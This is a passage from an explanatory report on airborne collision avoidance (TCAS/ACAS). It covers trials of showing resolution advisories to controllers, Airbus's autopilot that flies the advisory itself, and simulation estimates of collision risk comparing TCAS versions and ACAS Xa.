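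The next trial let them control the traffic. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) covers 48 simulation runs in late 2005 with 12 controllers from four centres. They worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other planning and coordinating. Each run included one RA. In half the runs, the controllers saw an alert beside the aircraft's symbol, with an arrow or line showing the direction. The people playing the pilots either reported the RA immediately or waited until the conflict was over.

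| Result | 24 runs with the display | 24 runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an instruction contrary to an RA | 0 | 2 |
| Runs with a loss of separation after the RA | 8 | 8 |
| Runs in which the controller gave traffic information | 5 | 12 |

The two contrary instructions are the most quoted result and also the weakest. Even if the display made no difference, there was about a one in four chance that both would occur in the runs without it. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that two cases are too few for a statistical conclusion, but doubts that either would have happened in the same way with the display. In both cases, the controller was trying to prevent a conflict with a third aircraft. In one, the pilot had already reported the RA, so the controller's problem was not a lack of information.

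More discouragingly, losses of separation were just as common with the display, and all of them involved at least one aircraft that had been in the RA encounter. Supporters had hoped that earlier notice would help controllers protect other traffic, but this trial showed no sign of this benefit.

The display's clearest benefit appeared in a memory test after each run. When a pilot's or controller's mistake had caused the RA, controllers who had seen the display remembered the conflict better. When the cause was a fast climb or descent before levelling off, the display made no difference. It helped no more when the pilot reported late than when the pilot reported at once, although late reports are the main reason for having it. With only 12 controllers, the trial could easily have missed such an effect.

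Controllers rated their workload about the same with and without the display. To test whether the display distracted controllers, the people playing the pilots made unrelated requests after the conflict. Controllers answered 67 of the 80 properly recorded requests correctly and promptly, so the requests were probably too easy to reveal much. After RAs caused by mistakes, controllers with the display tended to hand more aircraft over late to the next sector, but not significantly more. The trial was too small to settle whether the display was a distraction. EUROCONTROL's report on the trial found no evidence that it was, but EUROCONTROL's closing report on FARADS warned that controllers might have understood the RA better but been less aware of other aircraft.

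The controllers disagreed about whether the display was useful. After each run with it, both controllers rated whether it had helped them understand the situation. Of the 47 ratings, 19 were low and 22 were high. Seven of the 12 controllers found the RA information confusing at least once, for example because labels overlapped or the RA reversed, and one controller rejected the whole idea.

Later simulations added little. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2T Experimental Report* (2007) describes a small trial in January 2006 with four approach controllers. At low altitude, aircraft had to come so close to trigger an RA that the traffic seemed unrealistic, and EUROCONTROL left the results out of its main findings. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), simulations at Langen in Germany confirmed that the display was feasible, but they could not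 reproduce authentic RAs and so produced no measurements. They also did not establish the best procedure or the effect on safety.

Reports of near misses in real traffic are another possible source of evidence. *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems* proposes using them to estimate how often a display would have helped or done harm. It also argues for the simplest display that would improve safety.

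### What the alert does not tell the controller

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, opposes RA downlink. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by Belgium's air navigation provider, Belgocontrol, sets out IFATCA's reasons. When a pilot reports an RA, the controller learns that the RA exists, that the crew is following it and that the aircraft is leaving its clearance. IFATCA argues that an automatic message confirms none of these.

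According to SKYbrary, it is possible but unlikely that a controller would see a resolution advisory (RA) that the pilot does not have. EUROCONTROL specialists told Belgocontrol that they had never found an error in the type of RA transmitted. Faulty avionics send empty messages, which can make up as much as 95 per cent of the total, but software can recognise and filter them out.

IFATCA's second point is much stronger because radar recordings show that many crews do not follow their RAs. A controller who sees "climb" on the screen and assumes the aircraft will climb will often be wrong.

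Most European resolution advisories (RAs) tell the crew to level off, often when they were about to do so anyway. Belgocontrol classed 104 of the RAs reported in Belgian airspace in 2015 as unnecessary and 20 as useful. Pilots have to report an RA only if it requires them to depart from their clearance, but the downlink also includes those that don't. The UK Civil Aviation Authority worried that a controller who saw such an RA might stop giving instructions to an aircraft that still needed them. It told British providers not to display RAs, and also objected that nobody could guarantee the data or had written procedures for using it.

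Showing controllers the type of resolution advisory would help, but they could not tell from the type alone whether the aircraft would leave its clearance. That also depends on the level the crew was already heading for. Dehn concluded that controllers need to know as early as possible whether an aircraft will leave its clearance.

The display can also be out of date. If TCAS reverses a climb to a descent, the controller may see the old arrow for several seconds. SKYbrary points out that the same delay affects everything else on a radar screen, but a controller who trusts an old arrow might give an instruction contrary to the new RA. A missing alert could do similar harm if controllers took it as proof that there was no RA.

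### Who is responsible once the alert appears

A controller who sees on the screen that a crew has a resolution advisory (RA) to climb is still responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. That responsibility ends when the pilot reports the RA or the aircraft departs from its clearance to follow it.

Licu describes three options. Controllers can treat the display of cockpit advisories as information only, treat it as equivalent to a pilot's report, or do without it. All the early adopters he knew of had chosen the first.

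In *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, by EUROCONTROL and Germany's air navigation provider, DFS, the two organisations' legal services suggested changing ICAO's rule on resolution advisories (RAs). A controller, "once informed of an RA", would no longer be responsible for separating that aircraft and would not be allowed to try to change its flight path. This would apply whether the controller learned of the RA by radio or from an automatic message. The change would also clarify which other aircraft the rule covers. The present wording might release the controller from separating every aircraft that the manoeuvre affects, including those without an RA of their own, which would leave them without a service they need.

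The proposal would give controllers a clear instruction, but it depends on crews following their resolution advisories. A crew may have a safety reason not to comply and may expect the controller to keep separating the aircraft. The pilot also does not know when the message has reached the ground. Belgocontrol objected that crews would not know whether they still had a controller's service, especially since not every centre has the display.

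Showing controllers the RA for information only therefore seems the better choice, provided that they also learn not to contradict it. If the crew does not respond to the RA, controllers may still have to act, preferably by ordering a turn.

Controllers in the 2005 trial feared that a court might blame them if they saw a pilot ignoring a resolution advisory and said nothing. Their employers worry about liability with or without the display. After a collision, lawyers could use the display against a provider that had it, or criticise a provider that had the data and withheld it. Licu thinks this second risk may have led many early adopters to introduce the display. Belgocontrol's lawyers saw no problem with it if the manual clearly said it was for information only, but they accepted that a court would judge each case on its facts.

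### Whether to do anything except refrain

One pair of controllers in the 2005 trial thought the display would need special training, because most alerts on a controller's screen call for action, while an RA alert mainly means that the controller should hold back. Some critics fear that the display would tempt controllers to intervene.

The controller may still tell the crew where the other aircraft is. Controllers did this in 12 runs without the display and in five with it. The trial's designers at first saw the fall as a drawback of the display, because they counted these messages as good performance. They changed their minds after discussions with pilots and controllers. An extra message distracts a busy crew and may be wrong, as the "2 o'clock" report over Überlingen was, so the fall may even be an advantage.

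Warning or moving a third aircraft is more useful, because its crew may not know that another aircraft has left its level. But controllers gave traffic information to a third aircraft only once in the 48 runs. Providers that want this benefit will probably have to train controllers to look for it.

### Which centres use the display

The most detailed account of national practice is from 2017, when Belgocontrol compared its own use with that of other providers. SKYbrary's page was last edited in March 2025 but still describes adoption as of April 2015.

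| Country or centre | Position as reported by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Displays RAs for information only |
| Hungary | Displays RAs for information only |
| Luxembourg | Introduced the display in 2009 |
| Belgium | Had the display, and its study recommended keeping it without the audible alert |
| Germany | Considering it |
| Maastricht (EUROCONTROL's upper-airspace centre) | No plans yet |
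| United Kingdom | Regulator's policy was not to display RAs |
| France and United States | Decided against it |
| Tokyo | Had installed it but disabled it by 2012 |

Belfast and Cardiff had also disabled their displays of cockpit advisories by 2012, according to a working paper for an ICAO conference that year, quoted by Belgocontrol. One reason was that controllers already had many alerts on crowded screens. According to the paper, controllers also could not be sure whether a pilot would comply with an advisory or when their own responsibility for separating the aircraft would resume.

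The Czech and Hungarian providers both leave the controller responsible until the pilot reports, but use the display somewhat differently. The Czech system shows the direction of the RA in red above the call sign within two seconds, and controllers train not to contradict it. Hungarian rules tell controllers to disregard the displayed RA when issuing clearances, though in practice they usually wait for the pilot to confirm it. If they suspect a false alert, they ask the pilot. Hungary's safety unit had received few comments about the display.

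Licu reports that controllers at the providers that adopted the display early did not feel much need for it, but almost none wanted to lose it once they had used it. This suggests that the display is not much of a nuisance in daily work. It doesn't show that controllers give fewer contrary instructions with the display, because the providers' accounts include no counts from before and after its introduction.

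Licu also thought that the international associations of controllers and pilots would accept RA downlink if everyone's role were clear. Although IFATCA, the controllers' association, has declared its opposition, it would accept a mandatory display on certain conditions, including clear legal responsibilities, no delay and very few false or nuisance alerts.

According to Belgocontrol, ICAO's rules allow for showing RAs to controllers but contain no procedure for using them. FARADS originally recommended reviewing the ICAO procedures, but the recommendation was dropped after one of EUROCONTROL's advisory teams objected in October 2006. Two weeks later, another team advised against early adoption, partly because nobody had yet worked on procedures.

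## Autopilots that fly the advisory themselves

Radar recordings show that many crews respond weakly or not at all to a resolution advisory (RA), and displaying the RA on the controller's screen does not make them follow it. Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot, so the aircraft starts the manoeuvre on its own unless the pilots stop it.

### Why hand-flown responses go wrong

IATA tells crews to disengage the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves when an RA sounds. On an Airbus without the coupled function, the pilots also switch off the flight director, the bars on the main display that show how far to pitch and bank. They then raise or lower the nose until the vertical speed needle reaches the green band.

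Pilots rarely fly this way except when following an advisory. FlightGlobal describes it as a delicate manoeuvre on a relatively unfamiliar instrument, which often makes pilots over-react. Botargues, the Airbus engineer who led the project, blamed surprise and stress for responses that were late, excessive or in the wrong direction, some of which had injured people in the cabin. To imitate real crews, the simulations in SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* use vertical speeds from 730 to 3,900 ft per minute. At these speeds, an aircraft climbs or descends between about 120 and 650 ft in ten seconds.

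### What the coupled function does

European regulators certified the function on the A380 in August 2009. Suppose an aircraft equipped with it is cruising at FL 360 on autopilot.

When a TA sounds, the TCAS mode arms but does not yet change the aircraft's path. The word "TCAS" appears in blue among the autopilot's modes, and the pilot flying announces "TCAS blue" and checks that the autothrust is on. If the word does not appear, the pilot prepares to fly by hand.

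If TCAS then issues a climb RA, the mode engages without any action from the pilots. The autopilot aims for 1,700 ft per minute, 200 more than TCAS requires. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* explains that, in Airbus's trials with pilots, a needle at the edge of the green band could be misleading. An earlier design, which Botargues described in 2008, had a margin of only 100 ft per minute. For a level-off RA, the autopilot aims for zero with no margin. The automatic thrust holds a safe speed, and the aircraft stays on its horizontal route.

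An autopilot can respond to an RA at once, while TCAS allows a pilot five seconds. SESAR gives the example of an autopilot that increases its acceleration by 0.03 g every second. By the time the standard pilot reached 1,500 ft per minute, about eight seconds after the RA, the autopilot would have gained about 80 ft and the pilot about 40 ft. The autopilot's acceleration would peak at about 0.22 g, slightly less than the pilot's 0.25 g.

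During a "Monitor vertical speed" or level-off RA, the autopilot can still level off at the altitude the pilots selected. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot in a climb has to watch for that altitude while following the RA. After "Clear of conflict", the autopilot returns towards the selected altitude at 1,000 ft per minute.

The pilots check that the needle reaches the green band and report the RA as usual. Afterwards they adjust the aircraft's return to suit the controller's instructions. They can disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly the RA by hand. If the autopilot is already off when the RA comes, it stays off, and the flight director shows the pilot what pitch to fly. Its bars reappear if the pilots had switched them off.

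### Which aircraft have it

All A350s and A380s have the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. Airlines can add it to many older aircraft. In September 2021 it was active on 33 per cent of A330s and 31 per cent of the A320 family, according to EUROCONTROL. Some of the others had the necessary equipment, but their airlines had not activated the function. Issue 45 of Airbus' technical magazine, *FAST* (2009), included the A340 in the certification plan, but EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide lists the function as unavailable for that aircraft. The function was not yet available with ACAS Xa either.

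According to SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, collision avoidance systems are not connected to the autopilot, with Airbus's function the only exception. In December 2010, the American standards body RTCA issued guidance on coupling TCAS to autopilots, which gave other manufacturers a published standard to work from. SESAR recommended extending automatic responses to all aircraft.

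### How much it reduces the risk

SESAR's 2011 assessment used a computer model of European traffic, without real crews. It measured the risk ratio, which is the chance of a near midair collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. In the model, one in five crews flying by hand ignored their RAs. The results below are for an autopilot that responds after four seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of g.

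| TCAS-equipped aircraft with coupled autopilots | Crews with coupling ignore RAs as often as before | Crews with coupling follow every RA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | – |
| Half | 32.0% | 22.5% |
| All | 30.9% | 12.5% |

If every aircraft had an autopilot that could fly resolution advisories (RAs), the risk ratio would fall by 20.7 percentage points. Faster and more accurate responses account for only 2.3 of those points. The other 18.4 come from following RAs that crews would otherwise have ignored, so the benefit depends mainly on how many pilots leave the autopilot on.

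Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91 per cent of resolution advisory (RA) situations. If crews in the other 9 per cent ignored their RAs as often as SESAR assumed for hand-flying crews, they would ignore fewer than 2 per cent of all RAs. The risk would then be much closer to 12.5 per cent than to 30.9 per cent.

However, the 91 per cent probably comes from few cases. At EUROCONTROL's rate of one RA in about 1,050 long-haul flights, 130,000 flights would produce about 125 RAs. Airbus also does not report how the aircraft moved, or compare them with similar aircraft flown by hand. The figure is good evidence that pilots accept the function, but it does not measure how much the function improves safety.

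There is even less evidence from simulators. Airbus demonstrated the function to seven airlines, and Botargues reports that all of them considered it a fundamental safety improvement, but these are potential customers' opinions rather than measurements of how crews performed.

Airbus also commissioned a study from the consultancy Egis Avia, which estimated that the function would more than halve an equipped aircraft's risk of collision. The study also found that fitting the function to 7 per cent of aircraft in Europe would bring as much benefit as installing version 7.1 on all of them. Egis Avia also helped prepare SESAR's assessment, and Airbus was one of the assessment's reviewers, so the two studies are not independent.

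Automatic responses are not always better than manual ones. If crews ignored as many RAs as before and every autopilot took seven seconds to respond, the risk ratio would rise to 38.6 per cent. The autopilots would also take seven seconds to respond when TCAS strengthened or reversed its advice, while the standard pilot takes only two and a half. SESAR therefore set minimum standards for the response: within three seconds at 0.15 g, four seconds at 0.20 g, or five seconds at 0.30 g. EUROCONTROL's guide gives 0.25 g for a five-second response. SESAR had said this might be acceptable if coupling made crews follow slightly more RAs.

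A fast autopilot could also let TCAS wait longer before issuing an RA. SESAR simulated RAs that came three seconds later, with autopilots that responded in two seconds. The risk ratio still fell by about 60 per cent, and some of the unnecessary RAs between aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft apart disappeared. But in one encounter, the delay changed a descend RA into a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. That aircraft then began to climb too, and the two passed 50 ft apart vertically instead of 1,200 ft. SESAR considered such cases rare.

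### The case for keeping the pilot's hands on the controls

A coupled autopilot follows false RAs as well as real ones, but this matters less than it seems because crews flying by hand have to follow them too. The more serious risk is that false alerts will make crews distrust the system. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) cites a simulator study of attacks on TCAS in which crews who thought the system was malfunctioning tended to limit it to TAs or switch it to standby. Either setting also disables the automatic response.

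SESAR's requirements do not let pilots block the automatic response in advance while leaving RAs on, because TCAS coordinates manoeuvres between aircraft. If a crew intends to ignore its RAs, the other aircraft is safer if its TCAS treats the crew's aircraft as unequipped than if it is coordinating with an aircraft that will not manoeuvre. A crew that distrusts the autopilot must therefore either turn RAs off altogether or wait for one and then disconnect the autopilot.

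IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, accepts automatic responses if pilots can disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre and are warned before the aircraft changes its path. Airbus's design broadly meets these conditions. The federation also wanted no automatic manoeuvres below 1,500 ft above the ground, to avoid unwanted ones during take-off and landing, but Airbus's function uses the normal TCAS limits, which withhold RAs only below about 1,000 ft.

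Pilots may also lose the skill to fly an RA by hand, though few get much practice now. A short-haul pilot who spent half of all flights in coupled aircraft would fly an RA by hand about every 12 years instead of every six. Almost all practice therefore has to come from simulators, and the training programmes that Airbus cites recommend simulator practice at least once every three years. Airbus wants crews to learn to fly RAs both by hand and with the autopilot, because the autopilot function may not be installed or may not be working. Teaching both procedures in the same session leaves less time for each.

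Airbus maintains that mixed fleets are not a problem, because pilots can check before the flight whether their aircraft has the function, and the blue "TCAS" reminds them when a TA sounds. But an RA occasionally comes without a TA, and so without that reminder. A pilot used to coupled aircraft might then wait for an autopilot that will not respond, wasting several of the seconds the function is meant to save.

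A crew flying by hand can fail to follow an RA by doing nothing, but a crew with a coupled autopilot has to disconnect it or choose another mode, and may have to explain that action afterwards. This probably discourages pilots from disobeying an RA, even in the rare case where they have good reason to. If a crew leaves the autopilot on and it flies a false RA into a conflict with a third aircraft, the pilots have followed the rules, and investigators would have to examine the equipment and the source of the false data.

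Near its ceiling, an aircraft may be unable to climb as fast as TCAS requires, and a pilot may also misread this limited response as a fault. SESAR found that climbing more slowly than required was still better than ruling out the climb, so it wants the mode to stay engaged. It warns that a message about the limited climb might lead an untrained crew to take over and fly the opposite way.

### Fighters and unmanned aircraft

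The US military's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014, goes further. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not acted, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It has to work even when the autopilot is off, so that it can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a tight turn.

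Auto-GCAS can wait until almost the last moment because the ground does not move. TCAS has to act much earlier, based on a prediction about an aircraft that may change its path, and many of its RAs turn out to be unnecessary. Airliners also normally have two conscious pilots. These differences make it reasonable for Airbus's function to leave the crew more control than Auto-GCAS does.

An unmanned aircraft's pilot is on the ground and the radio link may fail, so the aircraft may have to respond on its own. NASA cites RTCA's definition of automated collision avoidance, in which a system reacts to a resolution advisory without input from the pilot in command. European Union law does not require this of unmanned aircraft, because it exempts them from the rule that makes airliners carry a collision avoidance system.

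Even when the final manoeuvre is automated, remote pilots and controllers can disagree earlier on. Smith (2023) explains that some versions of ACAS X also alert remote pilots to traffic. In a trial by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, remote pilots with such a system noticed conflicts at about the same time as the controllers, or sooner. Pilots and controllers could then choose contradictory solutions, so NLR called for procedures to coordinate them. If an aircraft flew an RA after losing its control link, the controllers also preferred it to return automatically.

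### When the controller says the opposite

If a controller tells a crew to descend just after the autopilot has begun to follow a climb RA, the aircraft keeps climbing, as ICAO's rule requires, unless the pilots intervene. It does so even while they are still working out what is happening. Without coupling, the pilots can obey the controller as easily as TCAS, and if they hesitate, they do neither.

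If the controller's instruction to descend comes first and the pilots enter the lower level into the autopilot, the autopilot will automatically follow a later climb RA instead. If the pilot has already disconnected the autopilot to descend by hand, the function can only show the climb command on the flight director bars. The Tupolev's pilot over Überlingen was already descending by hand when the RA began, so coupling the autopilot to the RA might not have prevented that collision.

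If the pilots selected FL 350 before a climb RA, for example, the autopilot will head for that altitude after "Clear of conflict", even if the controller now needs the aircraft somewhere else. The pilots have to resolve this with the controller by radio.

Coupling does not inform the controller of the RA either. Airbus argues that controllers will notice no difference, because the aircraft does what they should already expect after an RA. But when more crews follow their RAs, more aircraft depart from the controller's plan. In one of SESAR's simulated encounters, the controller planned for two aircraft to cross in altitude. They crossed and passed 1,000 ft apart when one crew ignored its RAs, but with coupled autopilots they passed 850 ft apart without crossing. SESAR did not count this as a fault, since the RAs had worked as intended, but the controller would have had to make a new plan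 for both aircraft.

A controller can still order a turn. The TCAS mode controls only the vertical path, so the pilots can normally make the turn without disconnecting the autopilot.

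## What computer simulations estimate about the reduction in collision risk

SESAR used simulation to estimate the benefit of coupled autopilots because collisions are too rare for it to be measured directly. The same is true of TCAS as a whole. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, assumed that European airspace would have 3 collisions per 100 million flight hours without TCAS. Suppose that airlines install it and 100 million hours then pass without a collision. If TCAS made no difference, the chance of this would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The record would be just enough to suggest that TCAS helps, but not enough to show whether it halves the risk or removes nearly all of it.

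Researchers would need a billion flight hours without a collision, or about 13 years of the world's present jet traffic, to show with the same confidence that the collision rate had fallen below a tenth of its old level. Even then, they could not separate the effect of TCAS from that of other improvements made in those years.

### Unresolved and induced collisions

Researchers can simulate the same encounters with and without TCAS and compare the results as a risk ratio, the measure SESAR used for autopilots. Suppose a set of encounters produces 100 near midair collisions without TCAS. With TCAS, 10 of them still happen, called unresolved, and 2 new ones, called induced, occur between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. The risk ratio is (10 + 2) ÷ 100 = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

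Induced collisions make the risk ratio depend on how safe the airspace already is. If better air traffic control reduced the 100 collisions to 20 but TCAS still caused 2, those 2 would add 10 percentage points to the ratio instead of 2. TCAS would seem less effective even though the airspace had become safer. A risk ratio for one region or decade therefore can't simply be applied to another.

### How an encounter model works

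In the late 1980s, British researchers tested the TCAS software on large numbers of real encounters from radar recordings. Few of these aircraft had come close enough to be in real danger, and TCAS performs better when they have. Researchers now generate artificial encounters that resemble real ones but include many more close passes. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, did this for the United States in five steps:

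1. They took nine months of radar data from across the country, about 24 million flight hours, and found 393,077 encounters of the sort that TCAS should resolve.
2. From these they built a statistical model of how the aircraft moved, including changes in vertical speed and rate of turn.
3. They drew 500,000 artificial encounters from the model, each covering about a minute around the closest point. To get more precise results, they drew important types of encounter more often than they really occur and gave each encounter a weight to correct for this. An encounter drawn ten times too often counts as a tenth.
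4. They ran each encounter without TCAS, then with different combinations of equipment and pilot response.
5. They added up the weighted near midair collisions in each set of runs and divided the totals.

Without TCAS, about 3 in every 1,000 encounters ended in a near midair collision.

Arino and colleagues had much less data, with 2,387 encounters from about a million flight hours over France and south-east England. They treated each pair of aircraft as if the two had been on course to meet horizontally, then adjusted the vertical distances until the model produced 3 near midair collisions per 10 million flight hours without TCAS.

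The simulated pilots normally respond as TCAS assumes, but researchers can make them slower, gentler or completely unresponsive.

Simulations account for altimeter errors separately because TCAS receives only measured altitudes, which may be wrong. After each run, researchers add typical altimeter errors to both flight paths to estimate the true altitudes. Two aircraft that appear to pass 150 ft apart vertically may then count as a near midair collision.

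Arino and colleagues found that equipment also affects the risk ratio. Against an aircraft without TCAS, the ratio fell from 22.9 to 19.2 per cent if that aircraft reported altitude in steps of 25 ft instead of 100 ft. When both aircraft had TCAS, losing 22 per cent of transponder replies raised the ratio only from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent.

### Estimates for the software alone

The lowest risk ratios come from simulations in which TCAS tracks every aircraft and every pilot responds correctly. These ratios measure how good the advice is, not how much TCAS reduces collision risk on real flights.

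The MITRE Corporation made the first comprehensive American estimates in 1983 and 1985 by analysing everything that might lead to a collision despite TCAS. According to Arino and colleagues, the results were too optimistic because MITRE had not analysed enough real encounters, which turned out to be more complicated than expected. The British tests produced much less favourable estimates. In 1993 an ICAO panel settled on 11 per cent for ideal conditions, a compromise between results from several countries.

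Later studies separated encounters by equipment:

| Study and traffic model | Both have TCAS and both crews respond | Both have TCAS but one crew ignores its RAs | Only one has TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arino and colleagues, Europe | 3.3% | – | 22.9% |
| Earlier Lincoln Laboratory runs, Europe | 2.0% | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| Espindle and colleagues, United States | 1.59% | 9.61% | 12.29% |

The first row is for version 7. The second is for version 7 with the improved reversal logic, and the third for version 7.1.

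The remaining risk is about seven to eleven times higher when the other aircraft has no TCAS, because only one aircraft then responds to an RA and nothing coordinates the two. Arino and colleagues estimate that induced collisions, which would not have happened without TCAS, make up 13.7 of the 22.9 percentage points of remaining risk, or more than half. They concluded that designers should take every practical step to reduce these collisions, even though TCAS prevents many more than it causes.

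The American figures are lower partly because more of the aircraft in the American encounters were flying level, which makes their altitude easier for TCAS to predict than if they were climbing or descending. Between 60 and 75 per cent were level, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European model. In encounters with aircraft that lacked TCAS, Espindle and colleagues found that version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 10.8 per cent when the other aircraft was level and 16.1 per cent when it was changing altitude.

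The assumed danger without TCAS also differs between studies. Espindle and colleagues counted one encounter every 61 flight hours, which implies a near midair collision about every 20,000 hours if nobody has TCAS. Arino and colleagues assumed one every 3.3 million hours. American airspace was busier and had more light aircraft flying under visual rules, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than 150 times. Arino and colleagues warn that models built from recorded close encounters tend to produce far too many near midair collisions. They adjusted their model for this reason, but wrote that they would not wish to defend their own figure either. If the American rate is too high, the share of induced collisions is too low, and TCAS looks better than it should.

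### When a crew ignores, delays or opposes its advisory

When one of two equipped crews ignores its RAs, the risk ratio in the American model rises from 1.59 to 9.61 per cent. Unresolved collisions increase about fourfold and induced ones about fourteenfold. The higher ratio is not far below the 12.29 per cent found when one aircraft has no TCAS, so a TCAS whose crew ignores its RAs gives the other aircraft little extra protection.

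The upgrade from version 7.0 to 7.1 reduced the ratio for these encounters only slightly, from 9.85 to 9.61 per cent, because few of them need the new reversal logic. The upgrade was still clearly worthwhile, because per billion flight hours, when one crew does not respond, version 7.1 would prevent 187 near midair collisions that version 7.0 would allow, and cause about 6 that version 7.0 would avoid.

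Slow responses can be even more damaging. Arino and colleagues used onboard recordings from four airlines in the early 1990s to define a slow pilot and an aggressive one. They simulated both in the European model, with TCAS on all the aircraft that the European rules for 2005 would require to carry it.

| Simulated pilot | Start of manoeuvre | Vertical speed | Risk ratio | Of which induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
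| Slow | 9 seconds, 0.10 g | 500 ft per minute | 63.3% | 33.7% |
| Standard | 5 seconds, 0.25 g | 1,500 ft per minute | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| Aggressive | 5 seconds, 0.25 g | 3,700 ft per minute | 6.3% | 1.1% |

With 35 seconds' warning, the standard pilot gains about 710 ft and the slow one only about 205 ft. A weak manoeuvre can also turn a miss into a collision, because TCAS sometimes has to call for a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. If that aircraft was going to pass 200 ft above, the standard pilot ends up about 510 ft above it, but the slow pilot ends up at almost the same altitude.

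The aggressive pilot has the lowest risk ratio, but overreacting is still not a good idea because it takes the aircraft further from its planned path. The average departure rises from 189 to 453 ft, and departures of more than 600 ft become about twelve times as common. The model includes only two aircraft, so it leaves out any conflicts these larger manoeuvres might cause with a third.

Flying opposite to an RA should be worse than ignoring it, but Espindle and colleagues simulated only correct responses and no response. EUROCONTROL estimated a 0.046 probability that an encounter like Überlingen, in which TCAS failed to reverse its advice, would become a near midair collision. Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues disputed that number in *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling* (2008).

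The dispute matters because the estimated number of collisions is proportional to this figure. At 0.046, fifty such encounters a year would produce 2.3 near midair collisions. If one in ten of these was an actual collision, as Arino and colleagues assumed, there would be a collision about every four years, which is EUROCONTROL's estimate. Halving the figure would lengthen the interval to almost nine years, which fits the record after Überlingen better.

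### Estimates for the whole system

To estimate the effect on real traffic, researchers have to account for aircraft without TCAS, crews who do not respond properly, pilots who see the other aircraft and controllers who intervene. The consultancy EDS did this in 1995 for encounters with one equipped aircraft and concluded that TCAS would reduce the collision risk to about a third.

Arino and colleagues extended this method to encounters between two equipped aircraft. They built an event tree, a diagram that links the events that might help cause or prevent a collision and gives each a probability. It had 535 logical connections and included the chance that a pilot would follow a controller's instruction over an RA. They estimated that with TCAS on slightly less than two-thirds of aircraft, the collision risk in European airspace was 29.9 per cent of the risk without TCAS, and that extending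 the requirement to smaller aircraft in 2005 would reduce this to 24.2 per cent.

Much of the remaining risk came from encounters in which neither aircraft had TCAS, rather than from bad advice or disobedient crews. In a separate calculation that assumed perfect pilots, the risk ratio before the 2005 extension was 21.8 per cent, and these encounters accounted for 12.4 of those percentage points.

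The event tree also showed how much the crews' behaviour mattered. The last column of this table uses an aircraft without TCAS as the baseline and assumes that all the other crews behave typically.

| What crews do | Risk in the airspace if all crews do this | Risk to a single crew that does this |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every RA | 38.0% | 45.8% |
| Follow every RA, but slowly | 34.1% | 36.8% |
| Behave typically | 29.9% | 27.8% |
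| Never ignore an RA, but sometimes prefer the controller's instruction | 28.4% | 24.5% |
| Always prefer the RA, with typical accuracy | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Follow every RA accurately | 22.6% | 13.2% |

Always giving the RA priority over the controller's instruction reduces a crew's risk only from 24.5 to 23.7 per cent, while flying the manoeuvre accurately reduces it to 13.2 per cent. Disagreements between controller and TCAS are presumably uncommon in the event tree, so resolving them correctly changes the average very little. Their rarity does not make them less dangerous when they occur. Arino and colleagues published these figures four months before the Überlingen collision. They listed the probability that a controller was already involved in an encounter among the inputs that most needed better data.

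In the first row, the risk falls to 38 per cent even if nobody follows an RA, because TAs prompt crews to look for the other aircraft or call the controller. With RAs but without this effect of TAs, the risk would be 56.9 per cent. On these figures, TAs reduce the risk more than RAs do, but this result is uncertain because it depends on estimates of how often a pilot sees the other aircraft in time.

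Arino and colleagues calculated that uncertainty about how often crews respond promptly could move a risk ratio of 25 per cent to anywhere between 18 and 32 per cent. Uncertainty about the TCAS software added only 1.6 percentage points. SESAR's later estimate of 33.2 per cent for crews flying by hand is just above this range, though it covered different traffic.

### Comparing ACAS Xa with TCAS II

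The most detailed European comparison is EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022). Its encounter model used more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. Where the data showed a crew had received an RA, the researchers removed its effect from the flight path so the model would not treat a TCAS manoeuvre as normal flying. They then simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours with Xa and with TCAS version 7.1.

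When all pilots followed their RAs, Xa improved safety by 16 to 24 per cent, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position by ADS-B. When one pilot did not, the improvement was about 47 per cent. These percentages must refer to the risk that remains with TCAS, since TCAS already removes most of the original risk. For every 10 near midair collisions that remained with TCAS when all pilots followed their RAs, about 8 would remain with Xa. For every 10 that remained with TCAS when one pilot did not, about 5 would remain with Xa. Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer RAs.

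TCAS did better than ACAS Xa in some cases. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, the collision risk was lower with TCAS when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both crews responded, though the difference was small compared with Xa's overall advantage. Xa caused more departures of over 300 ft from the planned path. It also gave resolution advisories (RAs) in 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. The missing alerts were all in encounters where the aircraft closed very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found that leaving them out did not reduce safety. Crews trained on TCAS may still find it strange to pass close to another aircraft without an RA.

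The 47 per cent result probably matters most, because radar recordings show that many real crews do not follow their resolution advisories. But the simulated pilot in that comparison did nothing, while real crews often respond late or weakly.

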